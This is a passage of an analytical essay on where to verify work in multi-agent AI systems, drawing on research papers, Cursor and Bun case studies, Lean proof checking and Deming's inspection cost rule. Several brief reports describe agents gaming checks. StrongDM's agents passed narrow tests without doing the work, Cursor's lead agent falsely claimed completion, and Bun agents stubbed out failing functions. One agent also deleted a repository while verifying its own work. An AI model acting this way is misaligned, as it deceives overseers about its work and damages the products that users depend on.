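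Every prompt also contained the solution method, which was to move the smallest disk clockwise on every other turn and, on the remaining turns, make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. Meyerson and colleagues knew the correct decomposition before they started, and each step had one right answer. They say they tested the ability to execute a plan, not to devise one. In a preliminary extension, agents proposed ways to divide a multiplication problem and other agents voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit problem and 95% of the six-digit ones. But people have known how to break up multiplication for centuries, and nobody has a comparable procedure for assessing a firm's compliance with data-protection law.

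The method could still help with parts of the compliance report. Suppose each fragment is one short answer, such as how many days the company keeps a record, and each call has an independent 1% chance of getting it wrong. Requiring a lead of 2 votes would then make all 200 answers correct about 98% of the time, using about 408 calls instead of 200. The final reviewer with a recall of 0.9 achieved 82%. But if the 1% instead comes from two documents that the model misreads on every call, voting would confirm both misreadings.

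### VeriMAP: tests that come with the plan

Most fragments are paragraphs or pieces of code that never match word for word, so a system can't count votes on them so simply. In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Mitra and colleagues (2025) describe VeriMAP, a system in which the planner writes a test for each subtask instead. The tests are meant to catch output that looks reasonable but isn't what the next agent needs, such as a summary of every paragraph when the plan called for the key claim. The planner knows what the later steps require and writes the tests accordingly.

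The planner gives every input and output a fixed name and format. It writes tests as Python code when a program can check the result, and otherwise as instructions for a verifier model. A subtask must pass all its tests. If it fails any, the worker gets the reasons and tries again, up to three times by default. After that, the planner writes a new plan based on what went wrong, and the work restarts from the beginning.

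One competition problem shows how a test can bring in information from elsewhere in the plan. It asks for a value of x that does not solve the equation (1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0 for any value of a. A worker rearranged the equation to isolate a, found that the denominator was zero at x = 2 and x = −2, and gave both as answers. But at x = −2 the numerator is zero too, so −2 solves the equation for every a. A generic verifier, which saw only the rearranged version, approved both answers. VeriMAP's planner had passed the original equation to the checking step with a Python test. The test caught the mistake, and the worker corrected it.

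Xu and colleagues compared VeriMAP with a single agent using gpt-4.1 and with two simpler teams. All three teams had gpt-4.1 as planner and the cheaper gpt-4o-mini as worker. One team had no verification, and the other had a model that checked each result against the subtask's instructions. The table gives the percentage of tasks each system got right:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Team, no checks | Team, generic verifier | VeriMAP |
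|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (questions about news) | 68.4 | 67.0 | 77.6 | 78.2 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 90.2 | 78.9 | 89.0 | 93.9 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (harder programs) | 36.5 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 40.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.8 | 57.2 | 87.0 | 93.6 |
| Olympiads (competition mathematics) | 40.8 | 21.4 | 29.0 | 41.2 |

The team without checks did worse than the single agent on all five benchmarks. Splitting the work hurt performance until something checked the pieces, which is probably the best argument for process supervision in these results. VeriMAP's advantage over the single agent is less impressive, at about three of 74 tasks on the harder programs and 0.4 points on competition mathematics. The 9.8-point gain on competition mathematics cited in the paper's introduction comes from a separate experiment with OpenAI's o3 as both planner and single agent.

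Stronger planners didn't help everywhere. With o3 as planner, VeriMAP scored below a single o3 agent on HumanEval and below the team with the generic verifier on MultiHopRAG. With Claude Sonnet 4 as planner, it scored below a single Claude agent on both benchmarks, by 20 points on MultiHopRAG. Xu and colleagues suggest that when a model can already solve a problem directly, writing a good plan for it may be harder than solving it.

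Much of VeriMAP's improvement came from replanning. Without it, accuracy fell from 41.2% to 32.0% on competition mathematics and from 40.5% to 31.1% on the harder programs, below the single agent's accuracy in both cases. A failed test was therefore most useful as a reason to change the plan, a use of inspection results that Deming would have approved of.

The tests missed many errors where a program couldn't determine whether the work was correct. Xu and colleagues report how often each verifier accepted wrong work, apparently as a share of all tasks. On the harder programming tasks, the generic verifier accepted wrong work 71.6% of the time. Its team got the other 28.4% right, so the verifier seems to have approved every wrong program. VeriMAP got 59.5% of those tasks wrong and approved wrong work on 23.0% of all the tasks. On competition mathematics, it got 58.8% wrong and approved wrong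 answers on 55.4%, which is nearly all of them. Its stricter tests also rejected correct work on about a fifth of the tasks in each programming benchmark, while the generic verifier hardly ever rejected correct work.

### VReAct: a verifier for each level

VeriMAP tests the result of each subtask, but a plan can be wrong even if every subtask meets its test. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, propose separate checks for the steps, the plan and the final answer. They borrow the V-model from software engineering, which pairs each stage of design with a test of the same scope:

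| Level | What it specifies | What its verifier inspects | Built in the pilot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The request and what would satisfy it | The final answer | Yes |
| Decomposition | The subtasks, their order and what passes between them | The intermediate results taken together | No |
| Step | One tool, one input and the expected type of result | One result | Yes |

Each verifier starts with a *gate*, a check in ordinary code that requires no model call. A model judge may then review work that passes the gate. Ordinary code enforces the verdicts, so the agent can't ignore them. Rejected work goes back to the verifier's paired level. After a fixed number of rejections, the system declines to answer and names the level that failed.

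Afoud and Wu illustrate this with a program that loses the time zone from its timestamps. Two edits fix the problem, and each passes its own tests, but together they break three other tests that relied on the old format. Reworking either edit separately would not resolve the conflict, so the system returns to the decomposition, redefines what the two files exchange, and redoes only the edits that depend on it.

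So far there is only a pilot, with 47 runs on five questions that each require four linked facts. All the runs used one small model with 8 billion parameters. Two versions of the agent without verification answered nothing, and each of their runs continued until it hit a step cap or the provider's token limit. A version with verification and no planner answered eight out of ten correctly and declined the other two. But Afoud and Wu ran each question twice and report that the second pass reproduced the first exactly, so this is really four questions out of five. (The same report can't be quite right for the version with a planner, which answered one out of ten.)

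The pilot also can't show that verification caused the difference, because the verified agents had extra loop controls, including one that refused to repeat an identical action. Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this control alone might have prevented the endless runs, and they plan to test it separately. Their figures on cost are more encouraging, since gates produced eight of the pilot's nine corrections and a judge produced only one.

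Adding a planner made the verified agent much worse. Four subtasks shared a budget of twelve steps, which left only three for each, barely enough to search, read and answer. Mistakes also passed from one subtask to the next. In one question, the agent had to name the son of the Italian navigator who explored for England along the east coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. The answer is Sebastian Cabot. The agent correctly found that Esparza was born in Guadalajara, Mexico, but at the next subtask it named the wrong navigator, and from there it arrived at James Cook. Each result was the right type and appeared in a paragraph the agent had retrieved, so every single-step check passed. The second subtask had returned a person, and the third needed a region. Simple code could have caught this mismatch, but comparing subtasks is the job of the decomposition verifier, which Afoud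 and Wu have not yet built.

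## The case for checking only the assembled product

Every single-step check in VReAct's question about the Italian navigator passed, but the answer was still wrong. A reviewer who saw only the question and the answer would at least have been checking whether the answer fitted the question. The user receives only the assembled product, so a mistake along the way matters only if it affects that product. If a worker misreads a contract in a fragment that the planner later drops, checking the fragment finds a real mistake but doesn't help the user.

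A test of the result also doesn't depend on how the system works. A firm that changes its model, its prompts or its way of dividing the task may have to rewrite its step checks, but it can keep the same final test.

### Easier to check than to make

Finding a cheap train journey with five connections may take an evening, but confirming that each train leaves after the previous one arrives takes a minute. When a reliable check is this cheap, even an unreliable system can deliver good work by trying again. Let s be the chance that one attempt is free of defects. With a perfect check, the expected cost of a good product is

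Cost = (cost of one attempt + cost of one check) / s

The hypothetical compliance report has a 13% chance of containing no defect, so producing a defect-free one would take about seven and a half attempts on average. But retrying won't realistically help when s is practically zero, as it was for the 20-disk puzzle.

Some claims are as hard to check as they were to make. A reviewer can quickly check a statement that the company deletes records after 30 days by opening the clause behind it. But the reviewer would have to reread every contract to confirm that none allows transfers abroad.

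Faults in how the fragments fit together are a better argument for final inspection, because many of them don't exist until assembly. The report's 200 fragments form 19,900 pairs (200 × 199 / 2), and the fragments in any pair may contradict each other. Someone who checks the fragments one at a time compares none of these pairs.

### Proposals for a final reviewer

*OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) divides everyday requests, such as editing a slide deck with material from the web, into at most six subtasks. An agent can finish all of them and still lose a formatting requirement from the original request, so a verifier model compares the finished product with the request, and a repair step changes only what the verifier found wrong. The verifier also sees the answers to the subtasks, which gives it slightly more information than a reviewer that sees only the request and the finished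 product.

On a benchmark of 104 tasks, the system scored 0.804 out of 1 with decomposition alone and 0.821 with the final check added. The average time rose from 38 to 54 minutes. The verifier passed 95 products on the first check and sent nine for repair, six of which then passed. Luck could account for some of the 0.017 gain, and the version without the final check scored higher on 13 tasks. In one of the successfully repaired tasks, the agent had gathered the text and pictures for a slide deck but failed to edit the file. The verifier detected that the deck was missing, and the repair step produced it. A check on the editing subtask would have caught this too.

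Other developers have the lead agent do the final check. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) includes a prompt instructing the lead agent to stop delegating once it has integrated the code, then build the program from a clean state and test it against the requirements itself. In another of the paper's arrangements, one agent writes the whole program and uses helpers only to verify it.

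StrongDM, a security infrastructure company, forbids people to write or review code (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). It judges software by *scenarios*, which are stories of a user doing something from start to finish. A model evaluates the software's runs through these scenarios and estimates how many would satisfy the user. StrongDM often keeps the scenarios outside the codebase, because its agents had learned to pass narrow tests without doing the work. It also built working copies of services such as Slack and Jira to run thousands of scenarios an hour without touching the real ones. McCarthy reports no defect rates, so it's hard to judge how well this works. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the approach inverts how people assign responsibility for software.

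The best comparative evidence comes from single coding agents. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, tested 17 ways of adding verification to seven coding models. They used 31 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which involves work on a computer's command line, and about 30 from SWE-bench Verified, which involves fixing faults in existing software. The table gives the average change in the percentage of tasks solved, from the worst design in each group to the best:

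| When and how the check happens | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start tell the agent to verify its work | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 |
| Reminders during the work tell the agent to check recent changes | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 |
| The agent must recheck its work when it tries to finish | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 |
| A separate critic examines the work before acceptance | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

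The critic starts with a fresh context, runs its own tests and returns its findings to the agent, which makes the repairs. In one task, an agent translated a program from COBOL, an old business language, into Python, and its own tests passed. The critic then tried a transaction that pushed a balance below zero and found that the new program wrote a minus sign where the old one left it out, which broke the record format. The agent fixed the formatting and passed the task.

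The critic could not change the product, so its checks could not damage it. One agent told to verify its own work deleted a repository to prepare for another test, lost part of the setup, and failed a task it had passed without those instructions.

Zhang and colleagues also varied what the critic saw. Showing it the agent's whole working record helped on Terminal-Bench but not consistently on SWE-bench Verified. On a third set of tasks, which produced games and other visual products, human raters preferred the results when the critic saw only the task and the changes. Zhang and colleagues recommend this limited view as the default, partly because a critic that reads the full record costs 29% to 43% more. A defender of final review can fairly cite these results, since extra information about the process often brought no benefit.

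But the experiment doesn't show that checking late is better than checking early. The agent checked itself in all of the earlier checks, and only the late checks used a separate critic, so the gains may come from the critic rather than the timing. The experiment also had no teams, so there were no fragments to fit together.

Explicit proposals for final review by people are harder to find, though some developers assume it. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes agents that spent more than three weeks moving Cursor's own code from one web framework to another. They added 266,000 lines and removed 193,000. The result passed early automatic checks, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review.

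### Cursor's browser and the cost of perfect commits

Another argument for final review is that workers can repair one another's errors if nobody stops them at every step, and Cursor's best-known experiment supports it. In early 2026, the company had hundreds of agents spend about a week building a web browser from scratch. At the peak, the agents saved around 1,000 changes, or commits, to the shared code each hour.

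Cursor at first required the code to be completely correct before every commit, which is the kind of quality assurance at each step that Deming wanted. According to Lin, one typo or changed interface could then halt the whole system. Many agents left their own tasks to fix the same error and got in each other's way.

Cursor therefore let agents commit work with small errors in it and trusted other agents to fix them soon. Lin reports that the error rate stayed small and constant, though he gives no figure. A standard result about queues, called Little's law, explains how this can happen:

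Average number of open errors = errors introduced per hour × average hours until someone fixes one

Suppose agents make 1,000 commits an hour, 1% of them break something, and agents fix each break in six minutes. The code then has an average of 10 errors per hour × 0.1 hours = 1 open error. If the breaks are independent, the code is free of errors only about 37% of the time, so a rule that agents must wait for error-free code would keep them idle for most of the day. Without the rule, work continues and the number of open errors doesn't grow.

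This works only for errors that someone notices. A typo that stops the program from compiling gets attention within minutes. But if an agent writes a wrong rounding rule and nobody tests it, the rule stays in place, and such errors accumulate for as long as the system runs.

Since the code is rarely clean, Lin suggested a final pass before release. An agent would regularly take a snapshot of the code and fix whatever was still broken. He said this would probably be necessary but reported no test of it.

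Cursor seems to have published the browser without such a pass. emsh.cat's *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) found that recent automatic builds had failed, that people who tried to compile the code reported dozens of errors, and that Cursor had merged changes despite failing checks. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, noted that the first release also lacked build instructions, which Cursor added within days. Goldman's *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (2026) quotes the company's chief executive as saying that the browser "kind of works". Cursor had presented it as an experiment and expected imperfections, but some of these faults are among the easiest for a final reviewer to find, because trying to build the program reveals them.

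Other faults would have been harder to fix at the end. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gave the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, in the bottom 5% of the systems the firm sees. A quick pass before release also could not have repaired the architecture of an early, simpler version, which Lin admits could not grow into a full browser. He blames the original instructions for this.

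The project also provides evidence against final review. Cursor originally had one agent, the integrator, check quality and merge everyone's work. Hundreds of workers had to wait for it, and Cursor removed it. At 1,000 commits an hour, a gate that handles one change at a time has 3.6 seconds for each. The same objection applies to any single gate, including one at the end. A final reviewer avoids the queue by looking at a snapshot, but then has to review all the accumulated code at once. If a person could review 500 lines an hour, a million lines would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work.

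One version of Cursor's system had an independent judge that decided after each round whether the work was complete. Cursor removed the judge for simplicity, and the lead agent then began to claim that the work was finished when it wasn't. Lin thinks this agent had too many jobs, since it also had to plan, review code and merge the results.

### Cursor's SQLite rebuild and the hidden test

In July 2026 Cursor reported a more controlled experiment. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes how old and new versions of the system rebuilt SQLite, a widely used database engine, in the programming language Rust. The agents received the 835-page manual but had no access to the internet, the original program, its source code or its tests.

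Cursor judged the results with a test suite from the SQLite project that contains millions of queries with known answers. The score is the share of queries the new database answers correctly. The agents did not know the suite existed, so they could not tailor their work to it. This test is close to an ideal final review, since a database user also sees only the answers to queries.

Cursor tried four combinations of models for planners and workers. These are the vendor's own figures:

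| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Score at the four-hour cutoff | 11% to 77% | 73% to 85% |
| Final score and lines of code, Fable 5 planner | 100%, 64,305 lines | 100%, 9,908 lines |
| Final score and lines of code, Opus 4.8 planner | 97%, 19,013 lines | 100%, 4,645 lines |

All four combinations eventually scored 100% under the new system. Cursor had to pause one of the old runs before its second hour, after it had accumulated more than 70,000 conflicts between agents' changes. The new system had fewer than a thousand conflicts in a four-hour run with the same model.

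The scores at four hours support waiting until the end. Agents chose their own strategies, and some scored low for hours while they built broad foundations, then improved suddenly. A manager who stopped every run with a poor score at that halfway point could have thrown away work that was going well.

But the test suite didn't measure the size of the code. With Fable 5 as planner, the old system needed more than six times as many lines as the new one to reach the same perfect score. Some of the extra code in the old runs probably came from duplicated work. In the run that Cursor paused, planners that had no information about each other had created three separate packages for handling SQL, the database query language. Someone who only runs queries might never notice the duplication, but it would soon be obvious to anyone who had to change the code.

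Cursor's staff didn't rely on the score alone either. After each run they read the code and the record of the run, looking for shortcuts and for parts that the agents had neglected because no test covered them. Most of the changes that distinguish the new system are to the process, including shared design documents, a neutral agent that resolves conflicts, and several kinds of AI reviewer that examine work during the run. Better supervision of the work probably produced much of the improvement that the hidden test measured.

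### Bun and a test suite that already existed

Most tasks don't come with millions of known answers, but when an existing program is rewritten, the old version's tests already define what the new one should do. Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs, had about 535,000 lines of code in the language Zig. Its tests were in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged against a version in another language.

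*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator moved it to Rust in 11 days in May 2026, with up to about 64 copies of Claude working at once. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude. Model use cost about $165,000 at list prices. He merged the new code, more than a million lines, once every test passed on six platforms. On one version of Linux, there were more than 60,000 tests with nearly 1.4 million assertions.

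Cloudflare's *Introducing Kitesurf* describes a similar use of existing tests. The developers built a browser with AI help and used the public Web Platform Tests, which browser makers share, as their definition of success.

The test suite was the final check on whether Bun was ready, but Sumner supervised much of the work before that. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate patterns from Zig to Rust, which Claude wrote up as a guide. Other agents worked out and recorded how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Sumner read both documents and tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each change, one agent wrote the code and at least two others, who saw only the change, looked for reasons it was wrong.

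Sumner also watched the agents for most of the 11 days. When something went wrong, he changed the instructions that produced the code instead of correcting the code by hand. For example, when he asked the agents to make every package compile, some replaced failing functions with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours. The tests would presumably have exposed many of the empty functions later, but by then other agents might have built on them. Deming could have used this as an example of dealing with a common cause.

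The tests still missed errors. By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced, and he says the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, code inside a certain kind of check always runs in Zig, but Rust leaves the equivalent check out of release builds. One such check contained a necessary step, so live reloading broke for some projects in the release build, even though it worked in the developers' own build.

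Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asks how a test suite that missed so many bugs in the old code could be good enough to verify a million new lines. Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with the Bun project, so he is hardly neutral. But Sumner's own figures support him here, since the new version fixes 128 bugs that were present in the last Zig release despite the test suite. Kelley goes too far, though, in calling the new code unreviewed. AI reviewers examined the changes, and Sumner read a lot of the code beside the original, although no person read all of it.

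Critics also complained that the developers had changed some tests so that the Rust version would pass, according to *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* on the Dutch news site Techzine. Sumner says he skipped and deleted none, which doesn't rule out changing some. Changing a test can be justified. One test passed only if Bun reported an error when it read a file with 25,000 nested levels. The Rust version used less memory and read the file successfully, so it failed the test even though it was an improvement. An outsider who sees only that all the tests pass can't tell whether the changes were justified.

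For a port, 19 known faults in a million lines is a good result, and the test suite is a large part of the reason. The result is weaker evidence about new programs, which have no older version to supply the tests.

### Proof that a machine can check

Mathematics has a much stronger final check. In a proof assistant such as Lean, someone writes a theorem in a formal language, and people or AI systems search for a proof in any way they like. A small program called the *kernel* then checks that every step follows from the rules. If the kernel accepts the proof and someone has confirmed that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, the theorem is proved, even if a thousand agents guessed, copied each other's mistakes and threw away most of their work while searching for the proof.

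A final check by a proof kernel avoids most of the weaknesses of an AI reviewer. Barring bugs in the kernel itself, it catches every invalid step. It is not prone to the same errors as the agents that wrote the proof, because it applies fixed rules and doesn't interpret the proof as a language model would. It also catches errors in how fragments fit together. If one agent proves a result for positive whole numbers and another uses it for zero, each fragment may look fine, but the kernel rejects the combined proof.

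People still have to check the statement carefully, including every definition and assumption it relies on. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers (the whole numbers from zero up), and dividing by zero also gives 0. A theorem that uses either operation may be easy to prove but mean something other than its author intended. People must also check that no agent has added an unproved assumption. Even so, they may have to read only a page or two, while the proof runs to thousands.

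Bun's nearest equivalent to the kernel was the Rust compiler. It rejects ordinary Rust code that uses memory after freeing it or frees the same memory twice, no matter who wrote the code. That protection doesn't extend to blocks marked as unsafe, which hold about 4% of Bun's Rust code and often connect it to libraries in other languages. In one change, the Rust code would have freed memory that a C library was still using. The change compiled, but an AI reviewer caught the error.

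Few assembled products have a definition of correctness precise enough to use in a proof. To prove the rebuilt SQLite correct, someone would first have to turn 835 pages of prose into formal definitions, which could take longer than writing the database. Parts of the compliance report might allow a proof. If the law sets a maximum of 90 days for keeping a certain record, a program can check that every number in the report is 90 or less, but not that the 140th fragment took the right number from the contract.

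## What it costs to check early or late

The company pays for a person or a model to compare each of the compliance report's 200 fragments with its source document, even though about 198 of them are fine. It can save that money by leaving all the checking to the final reviewer. But a defect usually costs more to repair once other work depends on it, and even more if it reaches the user.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

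Deming (1989), in *Calidad, Productividad y Competitividad*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*, looks for the policy with the lowest average total cost. A factory buys parts, some of them defective, and builds them into assemblies that it tests before they leave the plant. Whether it should also inspect the parts beforehand depends on three numbers:

- p is the average share of parts that are defective.
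- k1 is the cost of inspecting one part.
- k2 is the cost of taking apart, repairing, reassembling and retesting an assembly that failed because of a bad part.

The factory must also replace each bad part, whenever it finds it. Let k be the average cost of finding a good replacement. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) gives the average cost per part of each policy:

Inspect every part: k1 + p × k

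Inspect no parts: p × (k2 + k)

The replacement cost p × k is in both lines, so it cancels. Inspecting every part is therefore cheaper when k1 is less than p × k2, or

p > k1 / k2

Below that threshold, inspecting no parts is cheaper. Inspecting half the parts is never the best policy. Each inspection saves or loses the same amount on average, so if one is worth doing, all of them are.

Deming's best-known example is a company that made televisions and tested every integrated circuit it bought. A test cost $0.30, and repairing a television with a bad circuit cost $30, so testing every circuit would save money only if more than 0.30 / 30 = 1% of them were defective. The actual defect rate was 0.015%. Each television had 60 circuits, so the company spent $18 per set on tests that saved it an average of $0.27 in repairs.

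In another of his examples, a department store passes transactions from one area to the next. Checking a transaction costs $0.25 and correcting a mistake later costs $500, so the threshold is 0.05%. The store's error rate is twice that, at one transaction in a thousand. Without checks, mistakes cost an average of $0.50 per transaction, so the store should check them all. Its error rate is nearly seven times that of the circuits, but the main difference is that a late repair costs the store 2,000 times as much as a check, compared with 100 times for the television maker.

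SPC for Excel warns that even when a factory should choose "no inspection," it still has to sample enough parts to know that the supplier's process is in statistical control.

### What the rule takes for granted

Deming assumes that a bad part always makes the assembly fail its final test and that a good part never does. He counts a part as bad only if it would cause trouble on the production line or for the customer. If an inspector rejects any other part, he says the factory should re-examine its inspection method.

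The rule also requires the factory to know p. Deming warns against skipping inspection without knowing the quality of what is coming in. The factory needs either a record showing that p would be below the threshold even in the worst batch, or a process stable enough for its average to be a reliable guide. When p is close to the threshold, the two policies cost about the same, and Deming would inspect everything because that yields information fastest.

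A company that assembles a new kind of report has no such record. It is closer to what Deming calls a state of chaos, in which quality swings unpredictably to either side of the threshold. For this case he recommends rules from Joyce Orsini's 1982 doctoral dissertation:

| Cost of late repair compared with inspection | What to do |
|---|---|
| At least 1,000 times as much | Inspect everything |
| From 10 to 1,000 times as much | Test 200 parts, and inspect the rest only if any of them is defective |
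| Less than 10 times as much | Inspect nothing |

The middle rule saves a lot of work on a batch of 10,000 parts but none on the hypothetical compliance report, because a sample of 200 would include the whole report.

*The Deming Inspection Criterion for Choosing Zero or 100 Percent Inspection* (Papadakis, 1985) compared the rule with several manufacturing cases. Practice in those cases agreed with the rule, and full inspection had saved money where the rule called for it. Deming wanted factories to improve their processes until they could stop inspecting every part. In several of the cases, factories had not reached that point after a long period, and Papadakis concluded that full inspection "remains necessary indefinitely". A firm that rents its model could also need full inspection indefinitely if better prompts and sources still leave p above the threshold.

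Papadakis also points out that the rule assumes every batch that reaches the inspector was made while the process was in control. If the supplier of a rented model changes it without notice, the old defect rate may no longer apply.

Deming's treatment of sampling drew published criticism soon after it appeared, including Barlow and Zhang's *A Critique of Deming's Discussion of Acceptance Sampling Procedures* (1984).

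### A final reviewer who misses some defects

The assumption that the final test catches every bad part is the least suited to AI work, because a report with the wrong retention period looks like any other report. Deming mentions similar defects in chrome plating, which may be so expensive to detect that the customer discovers them months later. His remedy was to improve the process, and his rule does not include the cost of such defects.

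The rule can be extended to include one. The extension below is not Deming's, and it has only its own arithmetic to support it. Let r be the final reviewer's recall and k3 the cost of a defect that escapes, including the eventual correction. Without a check on the fragments, a defective fragment costs k2 if the reviewer finds it and k3 if not. The average cost per fragment is then

p × [r × k2 + (1 − r) × k3]

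A perfect check on the fragments costs k1 each and prevents all of this. As before, the cost of writing a replacement is the same either way. The check therefore pays for itself when

p > k1 / [r × k2 + (1 − r) × k3]

With r = 1, this is Deming's rule again.

Suppose checking a fragment costs $0.50, repairing the assembled report costs $20 per defect, and an escape costs $2,000. Checking all 200 fragments of the compliance report then costs $100. The table compares this with the average cost of leaving the defects to the final reviewer, again assuming a 1% defect rate. It omits the cost of the final review, which the company needs in either case to find contradictions between fragments.

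| Final reviewer's recall | Defect rate above which fragment checks pay | Average cost of defects per report without them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | $40 |
| 0.9 | 0.23% | $436 |
| 0.45 | 0.045% | $2,218 |

The fragment checks waste $60 if the final reviewer catches every defect, but they save $336 if the reviewer misses one in ten. The two policies cost the same when the reviewer catches about 98.5% of defects, so at these prices final review alone is cheaper only above that rate.

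If defects are independent, as before, only about 13% of these reports start out clean, and about 18% still go out with a defect when the reviewer's recall is 0.9. The last row shows that a company would underestimate the cost of defects by a factor of five if it believed its reviewer's recall was 0.9 when shared failure had cut it to 0.45.

k3 is the least certain number. Deming wrote in 1975 that nobody can put a dollar value on an unhappy customer and the business lost as a result. He also thought Japanese manufacturers would have rejected statistical quality control in 1949, or still be studying it, if they had relied on cost-benefit analysis. In *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, Baudin (2017) accepts the logic of Deming's formula but says the cost of accepting a defective part is hard to assess and consists mainly of damage to reputation.

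The company needs only a rough estimate of k3. With a recall of 0.9 and a 1% defect rate, the fragment checks save money if an escape costs more than $320. A wrong statement to a regulator almost certainly costs more than that, but a wrong date in an internal newsletter probably doesn't, so the newsletter's publisher can reasonably rely on the final review.

### Cheap checks, human checks and overlapping checks

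The $0.50 price assumes an automatic check. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour and needs five minutes to compare a fragment with its contract, k1 is $5. The threshold at a recall of 0.9 then rises to 2.3%, so having a person check every fragment is no longer worthwhile at a 1% defect rate. A weaker final review justifies spending more on fragment checks. With an effective recall of 0.45, the threshold is 0.45%, and the human check is worthwhile again.

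Setting up a check also costs money. If a developer at the same hourly rate spends two hours writing and testing the checker's instructions for a report that the company produces only once, the setup adds $0.60 to the cost of each of the 200 fragments. At a recall of 0.9, this raises the threshold from 0.23% to about 0.5%. A company that produces the same report every month can spread the setup cost over many reports.

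No real fragment check is perfect, and its value depends on which defects it finds as well as how many. Suppose it finds half of them. If the final reviewer is as likely to miss those as any others, the check saves $1.09 per fragment, which justifies its $0.50 cost. If it finds only defects that the final reviewer would have caught anyway, it prevents no escapes and saves only $0.10 per fragment, by making some repairs unnecessary. A company that uses the same model with similar instructions for both checks may be closer to the second case than it realises.

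False alarms also add to the cost. If a check rejects good fragments, as VeriMAP's tests sometimes did with correct programs, the company pays for unnecessary rewrites and rechecks.

When defects cluster, it can make sense to check only some of the fragments, which the all-or-none rule never recommends. Suppose 19 reports out of 20 have no defects, but in the twentieth a bad instruction gives every fragment a 20% chance of one. The average defect rate is still 1%. The company could check 20 fragments for $10 and check the other 180 only if it found a defect. This would detect the bad report about 99% of the time. The average cost per report, including the damage from missed bad reports, would be about $19, compared with $100 for checking everything.

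Sampling works here because the 20 fragments provide evidence about the rest. Deming emphasised that this isn't true in a process under statistical control, where each check has to be worthwhile for that fragment alone. A developer who suspects a shared fault should therefore check a few fragments early, before all 200 calls have run. If the instruction is bad, the company also avoids paying for the remaining calls.

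### How Sherlock chooses which steps to verify

So far every fragment has cost the same to repair. When steps depend on each other, the cost varies with a step's position. Suppose 20 steps run one after another at $1 each. If the final reviewer traces a fault to step 2, the system must rerun 19 steps for $19, compared with two steps for $2 if the fault was in step 19. This is a reason to check the early steps first, as long as the final reviewer can find the fault and trace it to its source.

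*Sherlock* (2025), by researchers at Microsoft and the University of Texas at Austin, approaches the problem by measuring how much damage an error at each step does to the final answer. The researchers first ran a workflow normally. They then introduced a fault at one step, reran everything that depended on it, and recorded how much the accuracy of the final answer fell. They used three kinds of fault, in proportions taken from an earlier study of how teams of agents fail:

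| Fault | How the researchers introduced it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misunderstands its task | They changed its instructions | 28.6% |
| Information is missing | They removed some or all of what earlier steps had passed on | 18.7% |
| The agent does the work badly | They replaced its output with a faulty one | 52.7% |

Across more than 100 workflows and 15,000 runs, errors at the last step did the most damage because no later step could correct them. Errors at the first step did the next most, since a misreading of the request can affect everything that follows. Later steps often repaired errors made in the middle, but steps that combined many inputs were more vulnerable than others. The number of steps that used a result made little difference.

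*Sherlock* turns this into an order of priority. It verifies the last step, then the first, then the others according to how many inputs they combine, until it reaches the limit on verifiers. For the same budget, this produced more accurate answers than placing verifiers at random or at even intervals.

A company that can run only one verifier would therefore put it at the end, which supports final review. But the paper argues that checking only the last step wastes computing and misses chances to stop errors early. It also measures how much damage an error does, not how often errors happen, so its measure is closer to Deming's cost of a defect than to his p. If an agent in the middle of the workflow makes far more mistakes than the others, it may need a verifier more than the first step does.

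The system also has to decide what kind of verifier to use. The options include asking the same model to revise its answer, asking a larger model for a critique, taking a vote among several answers, and having models debate. A small trained model reads the task and predicts which option has the highest score:

U = P − λ × C

Here P is the expected gain in accuracy, C is the extra cost, and λ is a setting that the user chooses. A higher λ makes the system more economical but less thorough. Deming's rule has the same form. Dividing both sides of p × k2 > k1 by k2 and rearranging gives p − (1/k2) × k1 > 0, with 1/k2 in place of λ. A user who chooses λ is therefore implicitly deciding what an error costs.

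In the paper's measurements, adding one verifier to one model call multiplied the cost by as much as 53.2 and the time by as much as 28.9. In AI work, late repair may therefore be cheaper than an early check if a final reviewer can identify a bad fragment and a single new call can replace it. Deming could assume that late repair always costs more than inspection, because dismantling a television costs more than testing a circuit.

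To reduce the delay, the system starts the next steps while the verifier is still working. If the verifier approves the output, no time has been lost. If it changes the output substantially, the system discards the later work and resumes from the corrected step. The expected waste is

(1 − m) × cost of the work done in the meantime

where m is the chance that the verifier leaves the output unchanged. If m is 0.7 and the system has done $1 of further work, the average waste is $0.30. For most of the paper's verifiers, m was above 0.6 to 0.8 on instructions, code and mathematics. Some verifiers changed nearly nine outputs in ten on tasks that used tools, and running ahead of those would usually be a mistake.

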